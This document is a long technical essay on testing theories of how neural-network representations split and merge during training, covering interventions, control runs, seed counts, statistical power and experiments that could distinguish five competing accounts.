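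Removing a proposed cause completely is usually more informative than varying its strength. In the information bottleneck dispute, full-batch training removed the gradient noise that was supposed to cause compression, and compression still occurred. This kind of test may not be possible for an optimiser, because there may be nothing to remove. Muon equalises the growth of strong and weak directions, but it also changes which solution the network reaches, so a different final representation isn't evidence enough that the order of learning was responsible.

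### How an intervention can mislead

An intervention that makes the whole network worse will probably make the behaviour of interest worse too. In the BERT experiment, suppression raised the loss at 100,000 steps from 1.77 to 2.02, which might explain the lower grammar score. Comparing runs at the same loss instead of the same step addresses this problem. The suppressed model reached a loss of 1.76 at 300,000 steps, almost the same as the normal model's at 100,000. Its grammar score was still lower, at 0.62 compared with 0.74, but the two models scored almost equally on general language tasks, at 0.73 and 0.74. This suggests that suppression harmed grammar in particular, although the grammar scores are uncertain because each condition had only three seeds.

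Matching runs by loss can also hide a real effect. If a structure helps grammar partly by lowering the loss, comparing runs at equal loss removes that part, so researchers should report both comparisons. The total loss may also be the wrong one to match. At step 5,000, the model without a reward for copying had a validation loss of 3.76, against 2.67 for the normal model, but the 3.76 included all the tokens that model had no reason to predict. It had a lower loss than the normal model on tokens that copying can't predict.

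Another problem is that a network may do the same job in a different way. In Pythia-160M, changing the training data lowered one head's induction score by 0.26 while other heads became stronger. Tracking only the first head would have overstated the damage. A better test measures all the heads together and uses a task that only the original mechanism can solve. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) took finished models and removed the heads that copy single tokens. The models then paraphrased text instead of copying it word for word. A test of meaning could miss this change, which a test with nonsense tokens would reveal.

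Two mechanisms may also share parts. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a small transformer on pictures whose labels never changed, so it could either read the answer from the sequence or remember it. The network first read the answer from the sequence, then switched to remembering which label belonged to a picture, although it still needed to see that label in the sequence. The two strategies competed, but they used the same second-layer heads, and the first could not develop quickly unless the second was developing too. If researchers suppressed the second strategy and the first then failed to appear, they might wrongly conclude that the network needs to remember labels before it can read them. It would be better to intervene on the first layer, where the strategies differ.

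Finally, a penalty can affect more than its target. Grammatically related words are often close together, and the suppressed BERT models paid less attention to nearby words in general. That might be what damaged their grammar, rather than the loss of attention between grammatically related words. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty could affect some closely related factor. Applying a penalty of the same strength to pairs of words that are equally far apart but not grammatically linked would help to separate the two explanations. The copying experiment used a similar control, leaving random tokens out of the loss.

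### A protocol for mergers

As the parity experiment showed, checking which inputs have merged in a finished network isn't enough to test the claim that two representations merge because their inputs share a target. If the network fits its data, any inputs that have fully merged will share a target, whatever caused the merger.

A better experiment changes the target of one input partway through training. It starts with three inputs, A, B and C, that are equally far apart and have three equally different targets. A network with several hidden layers and small initial weights is trained until it fits all three. Their representations are then clearly separate, so a later merger is easy to see. Training with full batches, small steps and no weight decay rules out noise and weight decay as causes of the merger.

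An experimenter can then make two copies of the network from the same checkpoint, changing B's target to A's in one copy and to C's in the other. The copies start with the same weights and about the same loss, and each has one wrong answer to correct. If a shared target causes merging, B should merge with A in the first copy and with C in the second. A third copy, trained with the original targets, shows how much the representations move without the intervention.

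The two-point theory also predicts how far apart A and B should end up. With the settings of the earlier two-input example, where the encoder and decoder (the layers before and after the representation) had starting gains of 0.01 and 0.04, the first stage ends with a squared distance of 0.985 between A and B. After another $100\tau$ of training, the theory gives:

| Change after the first stage | Squared distance between A and B |
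|---|---|
| B gets A's target | 0.0015 |
| B gets a target halfway between its own and A's | 0.485 |
| B gets C's target | 0.985 |
| B gets A's target, but the starting gains were 4 and 1 | 3.0 (down from 3.3) |

In the third row, A and B may briefly approach each other because B's old output is now wrong, but they should separate again. The last row tests whether the initial weights must be small.

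Researchers should estimate the two learning rates from the first stage only, and write down their predictions and their definition of a merger before changing any targets. For example, a merger might require the raw distance to fall below a tenth of its value at the switch and the scaled distance to fall as well. The run also has to be long enough. After $8\tau$, the predicted squared distance in the first row is still 0.10, which would not count as a merger under this rule.

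Freezing the decoder after the switch would test the mechanism more directly, because only the encoder could then correct B. Under the theory, the squared distance would fall to about 0.0003 after $8\tau$, rather than to 0.10. In a real network, this prediction applies only to differences that affect the decoder's output. Freezing the encoder instead would leave the distance unchanged, but the network might still learn B's new target, so fitting a shared target doesn't guarantee a merger.

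If B never learns its new target, the run doesn't test the hypothesis. If A and B merge in both copies, something other than their shared target must be causing it. If they merge only when they share a target and the halfway target gives the wrong distance, shared targets do cause merging, but the two-point theory describes the mechanism incorrectly. The hypothesis fails if both copies learn B's new target and train for long enough, but A and B end up no closer in the copy where they share a target than in the other.

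## Which controls and how many runs does a fair test need?

The protocol for mergers compares copies of a single network, so it gives only one comparison, however many inputs researchers measure. Another seed might produce a different result. A fair test needs enough runs to distinguish an effect from variation between seeds, and control runs that show how large the difference would be if the proposed cause did nothing.

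### Runs, inputs and neurons

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish claims about one trained network from claims about the training procedure that produced it. Testing a network on more inputs gives more evidence about that network, but a claim about the procedure needs more training runs, because every input passes through the same weights. Neurons in the same network aren't independent samples of the procedure either, since they developed together. Theories of how representations split and merge are about the procedure, so each run usually counts as one piece of evidence.

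Suppose that accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. A researcher trains one network with an intervention and one without, and tests each on its own sample of 10,000 images. At 90% accuracy, the sampling error is only 0.3 points per network, so any difference above 0.83 points will be significant in a test that accounts only for sampling error. But even if the intervention does nothing, the two networks will differ by more than 0.83 points in 57% of such comparisons.

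With $n_s$ runs and $n_x$ test inputs, the variance of the average result is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma_x^2}{n_x},$$

where $\sigma_s$ is the spread between runs and $\sigma_x$ the spread between inputs. Extra inputs shrink only the second term. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 copies of BERT and estimated both kinds of uncertainty together, by repeatedly drawing random samples of the runs and of the test examples.

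A tiny change is enough to make two training runs differ. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), changing one initial weight by a single bit made the final models vary about as much as other sources of randomness did.

Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. Both conditions start from the same seed or checkpoint, and the researcher analyses the differences within pairs. If the results within pairs have a correlation of 0.8, this takes a fifth as many runs as an unpaired comparison. But a shared seed may not keep two runs similar. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained copies of an image classifier on identical batches after slightly changing the weights of one copy. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to make the copies reach different solutions. Small changes made just 0.5% of the way through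 training had much less effect. Pairs that branch from a later checkpoint, as in the merger protocol, should therefore be more alike than pairs that share only a seed.

### Clusters near a threshold

An average over seeds can describe a result that no run produced. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with 200 seeds at each model size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs formed two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped. With one run at each size, a researcher might see a sudden jump or steady improvement, depending on the seeds.

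They found similar clusters in a language model with half a billion parameters. They replaced its last layers with random weights and continued training on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions, with 80 seeds for each mixture:

| Share of multiple-choice questions | Accuracy across seeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | mostly near 0% |
| 10% | one cluster near 0%, another at 25% (chance) or above |
| over 20% | all around chance or above |

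Runs in the lower cluster had not learned to answer in the required format. The two clusters also appeared when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the questions instead of accuracy (p < 0.001), so scoring each answer as right or wrong did not create them. But the distribution of training loss across seeds had a single peak, so checking that runs reach a similar training loss would not reveal the clusters.

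Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well: the brackets are properly nested, or there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. There were 18 combinations of depth, width and weight decay, with 15 runs each. Every network scored at least 99% on familiar kinds of string. On strings such as "))((", where the rules disagree, some runs followed the nesting rule and others the counting rule, while a few only checked the first bracket. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule. Among deeper ones, the outcome depended on both the settings and the seed. (The 15 runs combined five sets of initial weights with three data orders, so they are not fully independent.)

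A small sample of runs can easily miss a cluster. If 10% of runs follow a different rule, a sample of five has a 59% chance of including none of them, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Other results vary much less between runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the Pythia models to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy and the information that probes could extract developed similarly across seeds. Only two runs were outliers, both at the largest size and both with sudden spikes in their loss. However, models of the same size with different seeds agreed only moderately on individual answers. The number of runs a test needs therefore depends on what it measures, and a small pilot study can help estimate the spread between runs.

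### Two task orders, one final dataset

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, used pairs of runs to test whether the order of earlier tasks leaves a trace in a network's representations. Both networks in a pair started with the same weights. One learned the handwritten digits 0–4 and then 5–9, for ten epochs each, while the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same batches in the same order. Networks tend to forget earlier tasks, so without this shared phase the two would differ simply because they had last seen different digits.

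Mutlu set a matching rule in advance. A pair matched at the first checkpoint where both networks had at least 97% accuracy and their accuracies differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Of 20 pairs, 16 matched within 10,000 updates. The remaining difference in representation was

$$H = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{conv2}} + \mathrm{CKA}_{\text{fc1}}}{2},$$

where the two CKA scores compare the networks' second convolutional layers and their last hidden layers. It averaged 0.139 in the matched pairs, with a 95% interval of 0.127 to 0.153. The paired networks also gave different answers for about 3% of test images.

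The matching rule can select a checkpoint where a pair's accuracies happen to be close, and leaving out the four unmatched pairs could also bias the result. At 10,000 updates, the average accuracy gap over all 20 pairs was 0.25 points, more than the rule allows, and $H$ was 0.153. The difference in representation therefore doesn't depend on which pairs or checkpoints the rule selected.

The difference did not fade with more training. In five pairs that Mutlu trained for 50,000 updates, $H$ was 0.153 at 10,000 updates and 0.190 at the end, though the rise might be chance (p = 0.060). In another five pairs, the two tasks were upright and rotated images of all ten digits, so both tasks used the same labels. All five matched, with an average $H$ of 0.162, so the effect does not require different labels.

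Mutlu also trained linear probes on the last hidden layer of all 20 pairs to see whether the two task orders left information about the digits equally accessible. Mutlu used an equivalence test, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real difference, so a non-significant difference would not have shown that accessibility was equal. The test starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least as large as a chosen margin, here 0.5 percentage points, and supports equivalence only if the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. With 500 labelled examples per digit, the average difference was 0.09 points, with a 90% interval of −0.04 to 0.22. This interval lies within the margin, so the test supports equivalence.

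That result applies only when the probe has plenty of labels. With 50 examples per digit, the networks that had learned 0–4 first had an advantage of 0.58 points (p = 0.027). Mutlu also calls the margin "predeclared" but the equivalence analysis "exploratory", so it is unclear how much of the test was fixed beforehand.

### The missing negative control

A negative control repeats an experiment without the proposed cause. If the result still appears, the proposed cause was not needed to produce it. Here, the control would be pairs that learned the tasks in the same order, but Mutlu reports none.

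Such pairs would have $H = 0$ if their training were identical in every detail, but the experiments by Kwok and colleagues suggest that a trivial change could leave a lasting difference. They measured representations with a variant of CKA and found that earlier and larger changes to the weights led to greater differences after training. Even pairs that ended up in the same low-loss region did not have identical representations.

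A suitable control would add a third network for each seed, with the same task order as the first but one initial weight slightly changed. If these same-order pairs also ended with an $H$ of about 0.14, reversing the tasks would have had no measurable effect beyond the general instability of training. If they ended at 0.05, task order would probably explain most of the difference. Pairs with different seeds, trained only on the final dataset, would help to show whether 0.14 is large. (Like the baselines for measuring tools, these controls show how much apparent change arises without the proposed cause.)

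### Five pairs pointing the same way

Mutlu suspected that ReLU helps the difference persist, because a unit whose input is negative has no gradient and can't adjust. Leaky ReLU keeps a small gradient for negative inputs. In five pairs for each activation function, the average $H$ after 50,000 updates was 0.155 with ReLU and 0.115 with leaky ReLU, and it was lower with leaky ReLU for all five seeds.

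This looks convincing, but the two-sided Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences by size and takes account of their signs, gave p = 0.0625. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect. In that case each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, and all $n$ have the same sign with probability

$$2\left(\tfrac12\right)^n .$$

This test gives its smallest p-value when all the differences have the same sign. That p-value is 0.0625 for five pairs and 0.031 for six, so five pairs can never reach the usual threshold of 0.05, however large the effect. At that threshold, the experiment's statistical power, meaning its chance of detecting a real effect, was zero.

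Six pairs make a significant result possible but not likely. If each pair has a 90% chance of showing the predicted effect, all six will show it only 53% of the time. With 12 pairs, even a test that only counts signs would detect the effect 89% of the time. A one-sided test on five pairs could give a p-value as low as 0.031, but this is valid only if the researcher committed to the direction before seeing the data.

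Mutlu also reports a 95% interval of −0.077 to −0.018 for the difference, calculated by repeatedly resampling the five differences and averaging each sample. All five differences are negative, so every average is negative and the interval has to exclude zero. It therefore adds little to the fact that the signs agree.

More pairs would not fix every problem. Training with leaky ReLU was unstable at the original learning rate of 0.05, so Mutlu reran both conditions at 0.04. The lower rate alone reduced the ReLU score from 0.190 to 0.155, almost as much as changing the activation function did. The ReLU networks in this comparison also had an average accuracy gap of 0.58 points, against 0.13 for leaky ReLU. Their greater difference in behaviour may partly explain why their representations differed more. Mutlu treats the result as suggestive.

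### Predictions fixed in advance

A researcher who can choose the layer, the checkpoint and the distance measure after seeing the results has many chances to find an effect. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effect, at least one will have p < 0.05 about 64% of the time. Fixing the main comparison in advance prevents this. The researcher should also decide in advance which runs to exclude and what result would count against the hypothesis.

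Biderman and colleagues describe how researchers predicted, before running experiments on Pythia, that models would be more likely to memorise text seen later in training. The first experiments found no effect of order, but later studies with better methods found one. Improving a method after a negative result is reasonable if the new test could also have given a negative result.

Predicting a new condition is stronger evidence than fitting a curve to known ones, because free constants can make the wrong equation fit. Yang's grokking experiment is a good example. Two different equations for how the delay depends on the weight decay $\lambda$, each with two fitted constants, come within about 20% of all six average delays:

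| Equation for the delay in steps | Prediction for $\lambda = 0.01$ |
|---|---|
| $9{,}700\,\lambda^{-1.23}$ | 2.8 million |
| $15{,}400/\lambda - 6{,}500$ | 1.5 million |

Results from the six known settings barely distinguish the two equations, but a run at $\lambda = 0.01$ could. Van Rossem and Saxe's two-point theory passed this kind of test with its predictions of final distances. A held-out condition should change something that matters to the theory, because a new seed with the same settings mainly tests whether the result repeats.

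Even a successful prediction doesn't establish a mechanism. Li and colleagues found that certain attention patterns on familiar strings predicted which networks would follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. But when they took networks with one of these patterns and made their attention uniform, the networks followed the rule more closely. The pattern helped predict which networks would follow the rule, even though it made them follow it less closely.

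### Standards for a theory of training

Biderman and colleagues propose judging progress by three increasingly demanding abilities. Researchers should first be able to predict a model's properties before training ends, and ideally before it begins. They should then be able to recognise when a run is heading for a bad outcome and intervene to redirect it. Finally, they should be able to design a training procedure that reliably produces properties chosen in advance. A procedure that works for nine seeds but fails for the tenth would not be reliable enough.

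They regard these abilities as signs of understanding, but not proof. A fitted curve can predict a result without explaining it, and someone who tries enough settings may find a successful procedure without knowing why it works.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, set more detailed standards. They want a theory to be:

- fundamental, starting from the basic description of how a network trains;
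- mathematical, with precise statements about quantities;
- predictive, with claims that simple, repeatable measurements can check;
- comprehensive, covering training, hidden representations and final weights together;
- intuitive, offering simple insight rather than technical complexity;
- useful to people who build AI systems;
- humble, or explicit about where it stops applying.

An intuitive or useful theory can still be wrong, so the predictive standard matters most for deciding between theories. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of realistic networks to break down in many small, artificial cases, which could include tasks like XOR and parity. The last standard therefore needs care, because a theory becomes almost impossible to refute if researchers state such limits only after a prediction fails.

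The test they call decisive is to calculate the exponents of scaling laws from first principles. These laws describe how a model's loss falls as its size, data or computing power grows. Researchers can already forecast the loss of larger models, but they do so by fitting the exponents to past runs. Similarly, the two-point theory predicts final distances only after researchers have fitted its two learning rates. To meet the first standard, it would have to derive those rates from the network's architecture and initial weights.

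## On which predictions do the theories disagree?

All five accounts allow representations to split, merge or both, so seeing a split or a merger rarely favours one account over the others. The accounts disagree about what causes these changes, when they happen and how the initial weights affect them. In the table, an asterisk marks a prediction inferred from an account but not stated in it.

| Account | Cause of a split | Cause of a merger | Timing | Larger initial weights | Result that would count against it |
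|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear modes | a distinction in the data | no distinction in the data* | strong distinctions first | stages blur together | weak distinctions consistently come first, despite small initial weights* |
| Two-point merging | different targets | shared target | plateau, then a quick split; mergers are slower* | mergers stop | same-target pairs stay apart in a flexible network with small weights and long training* |
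| Noise and weight decay | not part of the account | random steps or shrinking weights remove unneeded differences | mostly after the network fits its data | mergers come later* | the same mergers occur equally fast without either* |
| Critical points | the merged state becomes unstable | the merged state becomes stable again | at the threshold or long after it | the delay changes, the threshold does not* | small gaps grow both before and after the threshold* |
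| Nonmonotonic plasticity | moderate joint activity | high joint activity | splits within a few trials; mergers can be gradual | stronger links make competitors more active* | weak competitors merge and strong ones split |

No published experiment appears to test all five together. But several have varied a condition on which two or three of them disagree.

### Same target, different starting overlap

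Take several pairs of inputs, each with a single target for both members, and let the pairs differ in how similar their representations are at the start. Van Rossem and Saxe solved this case exactly. The squared distance between the two representations follows

$$\frac{d\lVert dh\rVert^2}{dt} = -\frac{\lVert dh\rVert^2}{\tau_y}\left(\lVert dh\rVert^2 - A_{\text{high}}\right).$$

Since $A_{\text{high}}$ can't exceed the starting squared distance, the distance can only fall or stay the same, whatever the starting overlap. The linear theory predicts the same. Weight decay should also bring every pair together eventually. With a continuous critical point, the starting gap would affect how long the change takes but not its outcome. Only the nonmonotonic rule predicts a U-shaped pattern, in which pairs with moderate overlap split while pairs with high overlap merge.

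Nobody seems to have run this experiment in full. Favila and colleagues paired similar scenes with the same face but did not vary how similar the scenes were. Wammes and colleagues used eight levels of similarity but no shared targets.

Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025), in *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, come closest to a direct comparison. They repeated pairs of tokens (x y x y ...) in the prompts of six language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, they chose 12 pairs in each of 17 bands of starting similarity and measured how the similarity of the two tokens' last-layer representations changed. Moderately similar pairs moved apart, which fits the nonmonotonic hypothesis better than simple Hebbian learning.

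This result doesn't test the plasticity rule itself, because the models' weights never changed. The two tokens also had different targets (y after x, and x after y), so an error-driven account would also predict that their last-layer representations differ. A prompt in which x and y were each followed by the same third token would be a better test.

Kolling and colleagues also found that pairs moved further apart when the second token's representation resembled those of many other tokens. None of the accounts based on two inputs in isolation would predict this.

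### Larger weights in the encoder only

Van Rossem and Saxe scaled the initial weights of all layers together, so their experiments can't show which layers have to start small. *From Lazy to Rich* solves a two-layer linear network in which the layers start at different scales. Let $\delta$ be the squared strength of the second layer minus that of the first, assumed to be the same for every mode. Training does not change $\delta$, and for a mode of strength $s$ in the data, the squared strength of the first layer ends at

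$$c_1^2 = \sqrt{s^2 + \tfrac14\delta^2} - \tfrac12\delta .$$

For the canary, the salmon, the oak and the rose, this gives the following squared distances in the hidden layer:

| Layer that starts larger | $\delta$ | Canary to salmon | Canary to oak | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first (encoder) | −2 | 4.83 | 5.41 | 1.12 |
| neither | 0 | 2.00 | 2.73 | 1.37 |
| second (decoder) | 2 | 0.83 | 1.41 | 1.71 |

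All three networks compute the same function. With a large encoder, the four items stay almost equally far apart in the hidden layer, as they are in the input. With a large decoder, the hidden layer emphasises the difference between animals and plants. *From Lazy to Rich* found the same pattern in simulations of a similar hierarchical task. The layer that started large stayed much the same for any task, while the layer that started small took on the structure of the data.

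The order of learning depends on the magnitude of $\delta$, not its sign. When $|\delta|$ is very large, all the modes grow together, in proportion to $1-e^{-|\delta|t/\tau}$. A network with a large decoder can therefore learn broad and fine distinctions at the same time and still end up with a hidden layer that reflects the task, so the absence of stages does not show that the data left the representations unchanged.

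*Get rich quick* reports that linear networks learn features rapidly only when their layers start balanced, whereas nonlinear networks can learn features faster when the first layer starts small and the second starts larger. This imbalance also shortened the time to grokking in modular arithmetic. The experiments did not measure distances between inputs with the same target, so the two-point theory's prediction that a large encoder leaves such inputs partly separate remains untested in deep nonlinear networks.

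The other accounts predict less about this condition. Weight decay gradually removes the imbalance between layers, so a large encoder should matter less the longer training continues. The nonmonotonic model makes no clear prediction, because inhibition limits how many hidden units can be active, however strong their inputs are.

Swapping the targets of two inputs after training would be a more demanding test. *From Lazy to Rich* shows that, in theory, a balanced linear network gets stuck at a saddle when its targets are reversed, while an unbalanced one learns the new targets. For a single pair, the difference between the outputs has to pass through zero during the reversal. If the decoder is larger, the encoder's strength passes through zero, so the two representations merge and then separate again even though their targets always differ. If the encoder is larger, the decoder's strength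 passes through zero and the representations never merge.

### No noise and no weight decay

The linear and two-point theories predict that mergers will continue without noise or weight decay, since neither appears in their equations. If noise or weight decay is the main cause, mergers should stop or slow greatly when it is removed. The evidence in earlier sections shows that neither is always necessary. Small tanh networks still compressed under full-batch training, and some two-layer ReLU networks provably collapse without noise or weight decay.

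Grokking looks like an exception. Yang tracked how spread out the representations of inputs with the same answer were, relative to the spread between answers. In the standard runs, which used weight decay, inputs with the same answer clustered as the network generalised, and this measure fell from about $10^{6.7}$ to $10^{2.4}$ within a few hundred steps. Without weight decay, it rose to about $10^8$, and accuracy on new sums stayed near 1%.

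The runs without weight decay were short, though, and rounding errors may have stopped their learning. Yang also appears to have measured the clustering on test examples, while the two-point theory makes predictions about training examples.

Networks also generalised faster with more data. With the same weight decay, those trained on 30% of the sums took 8,900 steps to generalise, and those trained on 50% took 1,250. The probe crossed its critical point slightly later with more data, at step 54 instead of 37, so an earlier crossing can't explain the faster generalisation. More data also made mergers more likely in van Rossem and Saxe's recurrent networks, but their merger condition doesn't apply directly to this transformer.

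Weight decay can also change how much the initial weights matter, so two theories of linear networks can disagree about their effect just because only one theory includes weight decay. In Yang and colleagues' linear model of how directions become parallel, weight decay applies only to the output weights. The hidden layer keeps growing because larger activations allow smaller output weights, and its initial weights eventually have no effect on the angle between the directions. *From Lazy to Rich* has no weight decay, and the initial imbalance between the layers permanently affects the hidden layer.

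### A spectral optimiser instead of gradient descent

The linear theory makes the clearest prediction here, which is that broad distinctions should no longer come first. Dragutinović and colleagues confirmed this in linear networks, but no one has yet tested it on nested categories in a nonlinear network.

The two-point theory assumes ordinary gradient descent. Applying the spectral rule to the theory's simplest case suggests that mergers would be faster. If a same-target pair starts with an encoder weight of 0.1 and a decoder weight of 0.2, both weights shrink at the same constant rate. The encoder weight reaches zero first, and the two representations merge completely in finite time, which never happens under gradient descent.

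The experiment with seven input sources gave the opposite result. In the network that Dragutinović and colleagues trained with spectral gradient descent, the seven versions of the number 3 can't all have had the same hidden vector. If they had, each output channel would have given the same answer for all seven, and that answer would have been right, because every channel had learned it from two of the sources. But the network failed on the combinations of source and channel it had not seen.

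Random batches might explain this failure, because the spectral rule takes a full-size step even in an irrelevant direction where the gradient is tiny, which could keep the versions apart. Repeating the experiment with full batches would test this explanation. Adding weight decay would test whether shrinking the weights can merge the versions when the optimiser does not.

Changing the optimiser should not move a critical point in the network's own loss, because the curvature of the loss depends only on the weights and the data. The change could greatly affect how long a split takes to become visible, however. The nonmonotonic rule uses no gradient, so it makes no prediction about this change.

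### Which member of a pair moves?

When the canary and the salmon split in the linear example, they move equally far in opposite directions from their midpoint. The original two-point theory assumes the same symmetry. Van Rossem and Saxe relaxed this assumption for recurrent networks, where the two strings in a pair can learn at different speeds. Under weight decay, examples of one class move towards their shared mean. In Yang's probe, the initial movements of the centres add up to zero, so if there are only two centres, they must move equally far in opposite directions. With 50 centres, one could move a long way while the other 49 each moved slightly in the opposite direction.

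Ritvo and colleagues predict that only the competitor moves when two memories split. One-sided movement alone would not confirm their model, because error-driven learning can also produce it. In the example that van Rossem and Saxe use to explain mergers, the network already gets one input right and moves the other towards it. If error drives the movement, the input that moves should be the one with the larger error or the faster learning. A good test would therefore make one input the competitor and give the other the larger error.

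No existing experiment settles this. Van Rossem and Saxe report distances between strings but not how far each string moved, and Favila and colleagues scanned participants only after learning. A distance table can show which member of a pair moved if it includes an input that stayed still. In the robin example, the distance from the canary to the oak fell from 5 to 4, while the distance from the robin to the oak stayed at 4. Since the oak did not move, the canary must have moved towards the robin.

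### Where the accounts do not compete

The linear and two-point theories share most of their mathematics, because the two-point equations are those of a two-layer linear network applied near one pair of inputs. The two-point formula for the final squared distance is the formula for $c_1^2$ above, with $A_{\text{low}}$ in place of $s$ and $-A_{\text{high}}$ in place of $\delta$. The linear theory covers a whole dataset and the order in which a network learns it, but it can't explain XOR. The two-point theory can explain XOR but doesn't cover the order of learning.

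With small initial weights, the final squared distance in the two-point theory is proportional to $\lVert\Delta x\rVert\,\lVert\Delta y\rVert$, so the inputs and the targets have equal influence. Yang and colleagues found the same balance in their linear network, where the final strength of each mode is proportional to the square root of the product of its strengths in the inputs and the targets.

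Their analysis of ReLU networks conflicts with this, because in those networks the inputs have more influence and the targets less. In the two-point theory, the choice of activation function can change only the two learning rates, which rescale the final distance without changing the relative influence of inputs and targets. The ReLU analysis assumes infinite width and measures angles between classes, so it does not refute the two-point theory. A direct test would be to vary the input and target distances separately in networks that differ only in their activation function.

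A critical point can specify when a split becomes possible without explaining what drives it. In a linear network with weight decay, the data drive the split and the weight decay sets the threshold, so the critical-point account adds to the linear theory instead of replacing it. *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks* likewise distinguishes the strength of a penalty on squared weights, which determines which features the best solution represents, from noise in the data, which determines whether a feature stands out enough for a particular method to recover it. The critical-point account conflicts with the others only when it predicts that a difference first shrinks and they predict that it grows from the first step.

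The nonmonotonic rule describes a different learning algorithm, so a result from a network trained by gradient descent can't refute it. It competes with error-driven learning only as an explanation of what happens in the brain, where both may operate. An error-driven network might also separate similar scenes with the same face if it had to identify each scene as well as its face. It is unclear whether the network would push them further apart than unrelated scenes, as happened in the hippocampus.

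### An experiment to separate the accounts

The protocol for mergers in an earlier section could be extended to test several accounts at once. As before, a deep network, here with ReLU units, first learns A, B and C with different targets, without noise or weight decay. The experimenter then makes four copies of the network and, in each, changes B's target to match A's.

Before training continues, the experimenter rescales the encoder and decoder as described earlier, which changes the balance between them but not the output or the loss. Suppose that A and B are one unit apart in both inputs and original targets, that the two learning rates are equal, and that both gains are 1. Dividing the encoder's last layer by $\sqrt2$ makes the encoder's gain 0.5 and the decoder's 2. Multiplying it by $\sqrt2$ instead makes the encoder's gain 2 and the decoder's 0.5.

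The table shows the expected squared distance between A and B as a share of its value just after the rescaling. The percentages come from the two-point equation:

| Copy | If correcting errors causes mergers | If mergers need noise or weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| weak encoder | 0.04% after $5\tau$ | little change |
| strong encoder | stops at 75% | little change |
| strong encoder, with weight decay | about 75% at first, then falls towards zero | falls towards zero |
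| weak encoder, with a spectral optimiser | complete merger | little change |

The comparison between the first two copies matters most. They start with the same outputs, loss and data, and neither has noise or weight decay, so nothing in the second account would make them differ. Rescaling may also change the effective learning rates, so the exact percentages are less certain than the prediction that A and B end up much closer together with the weak encoder.

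The experimenter should record raw and scaled distances, and how far A and B each move relative to inputs that stay still. Accuracy alone would not be enough to judge the outcome, since Braun and colleagues showed that networks with the same function can have very different representations. Twelve seeds would be a reasonable start, with all four copies made from each trained network.

Three additions would bring in the remaining accounts:

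- **Linear modes.** In a separate set of networks, a fourth input, D, lies exactly halfway between A and B and has a different target. A linear network always places D's representation halfway between theirs, so A and B can't merge without D. If they do merge while D stays apart, a linear theory of the whole network can't explain it.
- **Critical points.** After A and B have merged, B gets its old target back under strong weight decay, which the experimenter then lowers in steps. At each step, a copy of the network receives a small push that separates A and B. If there is a critical point, the gap should shrink at first and begin to grow once the weight decay falls below a particular value.
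- **Nonmonotonic plasticity.** The model of Ritvo and colleagues learns pairs that share between zero and five of their six hidden units and have a common output. The results should follow the U-shaped pattern as the overlap grows. In the ReLU network, the experimenter can vary the starting distance by changing how far apart the original targets are, and pairs should move closer at every distance.

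People could then learn the same kind of pairs, with both images linked to one face and similarity varied across pairs. They would do this in a scanner, which would measure their brain response to each image before and after learning. If only moderately similar pairs split in the hippocampus, that would favour the nonmonotonic rule. If pairs moved closer at every level of similarity, learning from shared targets would explain the result better.
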